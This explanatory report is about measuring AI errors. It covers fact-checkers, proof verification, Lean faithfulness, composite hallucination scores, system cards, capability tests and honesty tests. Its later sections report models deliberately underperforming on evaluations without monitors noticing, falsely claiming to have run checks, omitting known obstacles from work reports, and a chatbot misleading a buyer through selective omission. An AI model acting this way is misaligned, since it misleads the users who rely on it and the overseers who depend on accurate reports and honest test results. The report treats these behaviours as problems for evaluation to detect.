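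A text can also mislead by the order in which it presents true claims. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie to test this. They had GPT-4o-mini split each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, then shuffled the events and had the model write them up as a continuous story. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

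Each score below is the probability that a checker rates a randomly chosen accurate summary above a rearranged one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | What it examines | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Atomic claims | 50.45% |
| SummaC-ZS | Sentences | 51.62% |
| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 55.85% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 64.23% |
| DoveScore | Atomic claims and the order of events | 65.25% |

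FactScore, an early and influential atomic fact-checker, did about as well as guessing. The model it ran on, GPT-4o-mini, scored almost 14 points higher when given the whole text, because splitting the text had discarded the information that mattered.

Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to put that information back. It separates events from descriptions, verifies each against the source, and compares the order of the events in the two texts:

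DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, O is the share of pairs of events in the right order, and α is the share of claims that are events. A story with four events has six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives O = 5/6. If the story contains only those events and all are true, DoveScore gives it 83%, while an atomic fact-checker would give it 100%.

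DoveScore beat GPT-4o-mini's reading of the whole text by only one point, and did slightly worse on the most subtly rearranged stories. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. But a stronger model would not fix FactScore's problem if the model still judged each claim separately.

A rearranged story is strictly false because it describes events in the wrong order. But the premises in the coat answer are true in any order, so DoveScore would not detect the faulty inference.

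### Checking each step

In a step check, the checker tests whether the premises support the next step. In the coat answer, the checker should stop at the word "usually", because what is usually true of minors may not be true of this one.

Most published tests of step checking use mathematical proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately. If a module uses an earlier result, the model also checks that the conditions of that result hold. This kind of check would catch a proof that uses the extreme value theorem on an open interval.

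In one example, a faulty proof for an International Mathematical Olympiad problem included a lemma that a certain set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step used the lemma as though it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but contains both a positive and a negative number, so the lemma did not support the step, and the checker rejected it.

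Models are often too lenient when they judge whole proofs. Kong and colleagues tested this on 888 model-written proofs that experts had labelled, after filtering out those that were easy to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. It rejected 55.1% of the invalid proofs for the right reasons, so about a quarter of its correct rejections rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

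Running a checker several times and rejecting a proof if any run reports an error makes the check stricter. Suppose one run catches a certain error 60% of the time and wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs. If the runs were independent, eight of them would catch the error 99.9% of the time but would also reject 34% of valid proofs. Barkallah and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their method.

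Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, required an agent checking proofs to write out the argument for each step in more detail and list what the step relied on: statements from the proof itself, outside results and routine logic. The agent could approve a step only if each outside result had a proof or a precise source and applied in that context. Sun uses the term "contextual misapplication" for a true theorem applied where its conditions do not hold.

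The test used 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. A method got credit for an invalid proof only if it both rejected the proof and located the error. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs judged correctly (of 11) | Invalid proofs judged correctly (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
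| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

Only Sun's agent caught all ten invalid proofs, but it was no more accurate overall than the simpler sentence-by-sentence check. With so few proofs, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

The agent rejected three valid proofs because they relied on conditions that specialists take for granted. Two inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix, which is impossible if an entry is zero. The stated conditions allowed zeros, although experts assume the entries are positive in this setting. The third proof assumed that a certain group was linear, which is the convention in that field. The agent accepted this proof when Sun gave it the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. The premises as written did not guarantee the conclusions, so the agent's objections were defensible, but a referee in the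 field would probably have considered them pedantic.

First Proof's problems and much of the discussion about them are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sun repeated any run whose logs showed exposure to First Proof material. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects it had learned from online material about First Proof.

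### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every inference mechanically, so the check doesn't depend on a model's judgement of each step. According to Lean's manual, acceptance means the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and any files it imports.

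Lean would catch the misuse of the extreme value theorem. To apply the theorem to the interval (0,1), the code would need a proof that the interval is compact, which for sets of real numbers means closed and bounded. The interval isn't closed, so no such proof exists. Lean would also reject a proof that cited an invented theorem, unless the author added the theorem as an axiom or replaced its missing proof with "sorry", a placeholder keyword that Lean allows with a warning, so reviewers look for both.

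Lean cannot check whether the code states the theorem its author had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." It gives three versions in Lean, which in ordinary language are:

- **Version A:** If the set is compact and not empty, it contains a point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y in the set.
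- **Version B:** The same statement without "and not empty".
- **Version C:** If the set is compact, then for every y in it there is an x in it where f(x) is at least as large as f(y).

Version A is the intended theorem. Version B is false, because an empty set contains no points, so Lean would not accept a proof of it. Version C is trivially true, because x can be the same point as y. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but the proof would not show that a maximum exists, since its conclusion also holds for f(x) = x on (0,1), which has no maximum.

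The English sentence doesn't mention empty sets, so a faithful translation has to add a condition that mathematicians take for granted. Sun's agent rejected valid proofs because it didn't add such conditions.

A file can compile even when some or all of the intended mathematics is missing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists five ways this can happen when software translates a theorem automatically. The file may be empty, or it may define a mathematical term as "True". It may contain the right definition but no theorem, or have a "sorry" inside a definition. It may also state only one direction of an "if and only if".

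*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested whether Lean translations of mathematical statements that compile also keep the original meaning. Its agent produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed a faithfulness test, so about a third of the translations that compiled failed it. Passing required a score of at least 9 out of 10 from each of two language models, so some of the failures may have been acceptable. The gap between the two rates was wider for this agent than for any other system tested, and the narrowest gap was 1.3 percentage points.

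Lean can also accept a theorem whose original proof was flawed. Suppose the original proof goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, but the step to *b* is wrong. If *c* does follow from *a*, a program that writes Lean proofs may prove it another way. Lean will correctly accept that proof, and the faulty step will go unnoticed.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by translating suspicious steps into Lean one at a time. It counts Lean's result only if a model judges that the translation kept the step's meaning. On 350 olympiad problems, the system found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 read the proof directly. The remaining mistakes show that the system lacks Lean's certainty, since it depends on a model to choose and translate the steps.

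A user can also check the translation. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and then shows the students, in ordinary language, how it interpreted each step. A student who knows no Lean can notice if the system checked a different argument from the one they wrote.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a full check of this kind on the 17 million lines of code in Levent Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independent programs also checked the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean's kernel.

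One of the two tools was Comparator. According to Lean's manual, Comparator's result is meaningful only if the trusted copy of the statement is correct. People therefore had to check a short statement and the definitions it uses, but not the 17 million lines of proof.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that these checks do not explain the proof, which Alpöge released without a human-readable paper. Torres also describes the release as covering the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a broader statement. The communities certified only the statement in Mathlib, so their certification does not cover the generalized version.

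### What could play Lean's part in law and medicine

Guo and colleagues cite several attempts to apply formal checking to tax, law and medicine. The simplest version is a program that applies written rules to facts someone has entered. Dahl and Martínez used such a program to format legal citations, and it made no mistakes when given correct details.

In the coat example, a programmer could turn each condition of section 6712 into a question, such as whether the coat was necessary for the buyer's support. The program would need an answer to every question before it could report that she can cancel, so it could not skip a condition the way the chatbot did.

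Someone would still have to answer the program's questions. Lean would require a proof that the coat was or was not necessary, but in law someone has to judge this from the buyer's circumstances, and a court may disagree. If a model entered "not necessary" without evidence, the program's conclusion could follow validly from an unsupported and possibly false premise.

Translating law into code carries the same risk as translating a theorem, and legal rules are harder to translate completely because their exceptions may be in other rules and statutes. A program that contained only Rule 802, the general rule against hearsay, would wrongly exclude the defendant's remark about visiting his mother. Someone would have to find all the exceptions and update the program whenever a legislature or court changed the law.

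In medicine, a program could apply the kidney-test threshold for metformin if the test result was correct and the guideline was current. It would have more trouble choosing between the two eye drops, because that means weighing benefits against risks for a particular patient. Unlike Lean, it would also have to repeat its checks whenever the patient's record changed.

When no written rule settles the question, the closest substitute may be a panel of experts, such as the three doctors who rated each action in NOHARM. Their agreement is evidence that a decision is reasonable, but they could all have overlooked the same exception.

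## Why a single error rate misleads safety evaluations

A single error rate, such as the percentage of questions a model gets wrong, does not show which remedies would help. In a hypothetical example, systems A and B each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. A's errors are mostly fabrications, and B's are mostly misapplications. A remedy that removes 75% of fabrications and 10% of misapplications would therefore remove more of A's errors than B's.

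| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications before the remedy | 18 | 2 |
| Misapplications before the remedy | 2 | 18 |
| All errors before the remedy | 20 | 20 |
| Expected fabrications afterwards | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected misapplications afterwards | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| All expected errors afterwards | 6.3 | 16.7 |

The two systems started with the same error rate, but B now makes more than two and a half times as many errors as A.

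These percentages are invented. The first is close to the result in HalluHard, where search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures on research questions. The second is a guess, because the experiments on retrieval give only rough upper limits on misapplication. If the remedy removed a more generous 40% of misapplications, the gap would narrow, but A would still have 5.7 errors left and B would have 11.3.

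The effect of search on misreported sources is harder to predict. In HalluHard, search halved the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims whose reference was correct but didn't support them. It barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. With search, a third system whose 20 errors were all misreported sources might therefore still make about 10 of them, or nearly all.

### PRISM's composite score

PRISM provides a real case. Wu and colleagues publish a separate error rate for each of their four types of question, and also a composite called the H-Score, which is the plain average of the four:

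H-Score = (knowledge errors + missing knowledge + reasoning + instruction following) ÷ 4

Lower scores are better.

| Model | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction following | H-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.80% | 6.35% | 19.68% | 15.77% | 13.90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.31% | 12.80% | 17.19% | 10.85% | 14.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.13% | 7.24% | 25.59% | 18.15% | 17.28% |
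| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.33% | 8.99% | 21.63% | 13.84% | 17.45% |

Opus 4.5 has the best H-Score of the 24 models and Gemini 3 Pro has the second best, although Gemini 3 Pro did better on both reasoning and instruction following. Opus 4.5 leads mostly because of its results on questions about things a model should not know. The other two models in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5, look more like systems A and B. These two models have almost equal composite scores, but Gemini 2.5 Pro made more knowledge errors and Haiku 4.5 made more reasoning errors.

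The order of the top two models also depends on how the error types are weighted. The H-Score weights the four types equally, although PRISM has 2,995 reasoning items and only 1,933 that test for knowledge errors. Weighting each rate by its number of items gives 14.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 14.5% for Opus 4.5, which reverses their order. Neither weighting is the correct one, and under both, the difference between the two models is small enough to be due to chance.

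For open-ended tasks in PRISM, Wu and colleagues calculate the "hallucination rate" as the percentage of points lost, not the share of wrong answers. A grading model awards each answer up to 5 points, so a set of programs that all scored 4 would have a hallucination rate of 20% even if every program worked. The reasoning items also test summarizing and arithmetic, so Gemini 3 Pro's advantage of 2.5 points doesn't show that it misapplies facts less often than Opus does.

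HalluWorld, the benchmark of artificial worlds, shows larger reversals. In its grid games, Kimi K2.6 was wrong less often than GPT-4o overall (9.3% against 12.6%) but more often on questions about causes and consequences (47.4% against 29.0%). GPT-5.4-mini's error rate was four times GPT-5.5's overall (21.5% against 5.0%) but slightly lower on the causal questions (22.2% against 25.3%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the overall rate "conflates different failure modes". Someone who needed a model to predict the effects of its actions could easily choose the wrong one by looking only at the overall rate.

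### What system cards count as a hallucination

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, known failures and safety tests. It is often the only detailed account of those tests, so its definition of hallucination determines what outsiders can learn from them.

For GPT-5, OpenAI measured hallucination on ChatGPT traffic by the share of claims that were incorrect and by the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, ranked differently on these measures. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were incorrect (12.7%, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o), but a larger share of its responses contained a major incorrect claim (22.0%, compared with 20.6%).

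The two measures would also score a misapplication differently. The first, like atomic fact-checking, counts the false conclusion as one incorrect claim among many, while the second counts the whole response as a failure if the grader considers the conclusion a major claim.

Kalai and colleagues use "error rate" and "rate of hallucination" as synonyms when they discuss SimpleQA. By that measure, GPT-5-thinking-mini hallucinated on 26% of the questions and o4-mini on 75%. Their accuracy was similar, and the rates differed because GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the questions. Calling every wrong answer a hallucination does little harm on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts. On a test that requires reasoning, the same practice would count misapplying a real statute as a hallucination, just like inventing one.

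OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different test, based on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI has the new model answer, then reports how often the response contains any factual error (the response-level hallucination rate) and how often it repeats the flagged error. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, lists a test under the same heading.

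Under this definition, a wrong conclusion drawn from true claims would count as a hallucination if the grader treated the conclusion as a factual claim. "Your contract is automatically void" is a false statement about the law, so the laptop answer would probably count. It is less clear whether the coat answer would count, because a grader could read "you can cancel" as advice. Either way, a reader could not tell from the figure that every premise was true.

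The choice of conversations probably makes misapplications look rarer than they are. Users can flag only the errors they notice, and an invented book or a wrong date is easy to look up. The seventeen-year-old has no obvious reason to doubt the advice about her coat, because everything she could check in it is true. OpenAI warns that the rates are not estimates for ordinary use, since it deliberately chose conversations likely to produce errors. That warning concerns the overall number of errors, but the selection may also distort the proportions of different types.

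Some misapplications would lower a score elsewhere in the card. OpenAI tests medical answers with HealthBench, which scores them against a list of criteria, and with HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. Astra scored 64.7 on the professional version, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that recommended metformin to the woman with severe kidney disease should lose points on such a test, but so should a model that misstated the dose, and a reader could not tell from the total score which mistake the model had made.

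The health scores also show how much a single number can depend on a scoring rule. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On the original HealthBench, Astra ranked third of five OpenAI models before this adjustment and first after it.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations" as distinct failures. Judging by the names, the first concerns facts about the world and the second concerns material the model was given. The distinction is useful because a false fact and a misread document have different remedies, but neither name clearly covers a bad inference from accurate facts. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but a model could fit that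 description without getting any better at applying what it knows.

The settings used for a test can matter as much as the definition. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's announcement of Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Effort is the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. More effort doesn't help with every type of question, and in HalluWorld it raised the causal error rates of two Claude models. The best scores may therefore not all be achievable at a single setting. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

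### Capability tests

Developers also test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. Failure on such a test is reassuring, but for how long depends on why the model failed. If it didn't know how a particular program stores passwords, a user could give it the program's manual or let it search the web. If it had the manual but couldn't work out how to use the information, another document probably wouldn't help.

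The harmless tasks described earlier show how large the difference can be. Retrieved case reports greatly improved GPT-5.2's answers about unusual patients, but supplying the statutes barely improved essays on German law. If both tasks had been dangerous, a low score without documents would have been much less reassuring for the medical task than for the legal one.

Weak reasoning is not necessarily a permanent barrier. A harness can compensate for some of it, as ProofCouncil did on First Proof's problems, and new models can remove the barrier altogether. OpenAI sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to speed up AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra, released only eleven weeks earlier, did not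 reach it.

The test also has to include search for its result to apply to real use. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which it defines by what the model can do "with the right tools and access". A failure without tools would be little evidence of whether a model had reached that level.

An evaluator could learn more by repeating each failed task with all the necessary facts supplied, as in the coat example. If the model then succeeded, its original failure would be weak evidence of safety. To see whether GPT-6 Astra would cheat, OpenAI gave it some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The model legitimately solved 1.3% at its highest effort, though some of the problems may be impossible. Anyone who wanted to treat the other 98.7% as evidence of safety would need to know how many of those failures came from missing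 information, how many from weak reasoning, and how many from impossible problems.

A test that supplies the facts also would not reveal whether a model failed on purpose. When testers instructed Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors noticing. A model that did this on a capability test could fail again after receiving every fact, and the result would look like weak reasoning. OpenAI bases the Astra finding largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so the finding does not show that Astra underperforms deliberately in ordinary tests.

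### Honesty tests

People can mislead each other without saying anything false, which is called paltering. Suppose a seventeen-year-old asks a shop's chatbot whether she can cancel her purchase of a winter coat, and mentions that she already owns three good ones. The chatbot correctly replies that a minor's right to cancel has an exception for things necessary for her support, but it doesn't say whether a fourth coat is necessary, so she concludes that she has to pay.

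This could be a reasoning error, if the model did not connect the three coats with the condition in the statute. It could also be deception, if the shop had told the model to discourage cancellations or training had rewarded it for keeping sales. The answer would be worded the same way in both cases, and an atomic fact-checker would pass it.

An answer can also pass a factual test but fail an honesty test. OpenAI gave its models questions that would normally require a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the model's final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. A correct answer from memory would fail this test if the model didn't disclose the problem. At the highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

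OpenAI also looked for misleading reports about coding work, such as claims to have run a check that the model never ran. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. Most behaviours in this test are false statements about what the model did, so they are closer to fabrication than to paltering. OpenAI reports both tests under alignment, separately from hallucination, so at least false reports about the model's own work aren't just counted in a general error rate.

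Omissions are closer to misapplication, because a model could write a report that is true in every sentence and still leave the reader believing that the work went smoothly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

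An omission of this kind differs from an honest mistake because the model knew what it left out. In a coding task, an evaluator can often establish this from the log, which shows that the model ran into the obstacle. There is no such record for the coat answer, and asking the model separately about a fourth coat would give it the same kind of hint as asking about the exception.

The evaluator would get better evidence by asking the same model the same question twice, once as the shop's assistant and once as the buyer's. Ordinary reasoning errors should not depend much on whom the model works for. If it mentioned the coats only when it worked for the buyer, carelessness would be a poor explanation for the omission.

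A plan to mislead in the model's written reasoning might settle whether the omission was deliberate. The absence of such a plan is weak evidence that the omission was innocent, because OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

Anthropic's definition of honesty addresses paltering more directly than a hallucination rate can. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, it includes asserting only what the model believes to be true and not creating false impressions through framing. The shop's chatbot could fail a test based on this definition even though its statement about the law was correct. Evaluators would still have to determine whether the false impression came from a mistake.

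### Arguments for keeping one number

Separating the failures is useful because many people check answers, and the harm that remains after checking depends on the type of error. A lawyer who looks up every citation will catch an invented case before filing a brief, but may not notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. For someone who acts on an answer without checking it, the overall rate of harmful errors is the most useful figure, preferably weighted by severity, because both failures may cause the same harm. The buyer who wrongly believes she can cancel may stop paying and end up in a dispute with the shop, whether the chatbot invented a statute or overlooked an exception.

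A more serious objection is that the labels are unreliable, and there is little evidence on how well graders agree. Imperfect labels can still be informative. Suppose that graders mislabel one in five fabrications as misapplications, and one in five misapplications as fabrications. System A would then appear to have 14.8 fabrications and 5.2 misapplications, and B the reverse. A forecast based on these labels would be about 8.4 errors for A after the remedy and about 14.6 for B. That gap is smaller than the true one but large enough to guide a decision. The labels would be worthless if graders mislabelled half of the errors.

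Much smaller labelling mistakes could reverse the order of models as close as Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. PRISM and HalluWorld partly avoid this problem by labelling questions instead of answers, although a model can still fail a reasoning question for another reason.

Even with perfect labels, a small number of errors gives an imprecise rate. If a system misapplies facts in 2 of 100 answers, its true misapplication rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Measuring the rate of each error type therefore requires a longer test than measuring the total.

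Models that make fewer reasoning errors also tend to make fewer knowledge errors, but the exceptions are large enough to justify separating the two types. Wu and colleagues found that a model's rank on knowledge errors was more closely related to its rank on reasoning errors than to its rank on any other type. Their published rates give a correlation of about 0.68 between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. But GPT-5.1 had the ninth-lowest reasoning error rate of the 24 models and the second-highest knowledge error rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth lowest on reasoning errors and fourth highest on knowledge errors.

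A correlation across models also doesn't predict what will happen when a developer changes one of them. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the average of its four error rates rose from 46% to 62%. The model had become worse overall, but the average doesn't show that it improved in mathematics.

Separate error rates can support a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a company should release a model or a hospital should buy one, if the decision-maker sets a limit for each rate. A single number with one threshold is easier to use. But a hospital might accept a model only if its rates of fabrication and unjustified treatment decisions both stay below chosen limits, so that good performance on one could not compensate for bad performance on the other. The hospital would have to choose those limits, but a composite involves the same judgement, made by whoever chose the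 weights. Wu and colleagues themselves advise against using PRISM as the sole basis for judging a model's safety in healthcare or law.

### What a fuller report would contain

A developer could keep the headline error rate and publish the information needed to interpret it.

| Information | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Separate counts of fabrications, misreported sources, misapplications and errors that graders could not classify | Which remedies are likely to help |
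| Results on the same questions from memory, with search, and with every necessary fact supplied | Whether missing knowledge caused the failures |
| The share of questions the model declined to answer | Whether fewer errors came at the cost of fewer answers |
| The severity of each error | Whether a low rate hides a few dangerous mistakes |
| The effort setting and tools behind each figure | Whether one configuration achieved all the results |
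| How often independent graders chose the same label | How far to trust the separate counts |

The category for unclassified errors matters because evaluators cannot tell from some answers, such as the one about the winter coat, whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use it. Forcing these cases into another category would make the counts look more precise than they are. Misleading answers made up of true statements should be recorded separately, along with the evidence that the model had the omitted information.

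OpenAI could do some of this with little new work. Its test of user-flagged conversations already identifies a specific error in each conversation. Graders could label each error once as fabricated, misreported or misapplied, and OpenAI could then report which types each new model repeats.

A developer can estimate the share of errors that are misapplications by classifying a random sample instead of every mistake in a large test. A sample of 200 errors gives an estimate to within about seven percentage points, assuming the errors are labeled correctly. That would easily distinguish system A, where the share is 10%, from system B, where it is 90%.
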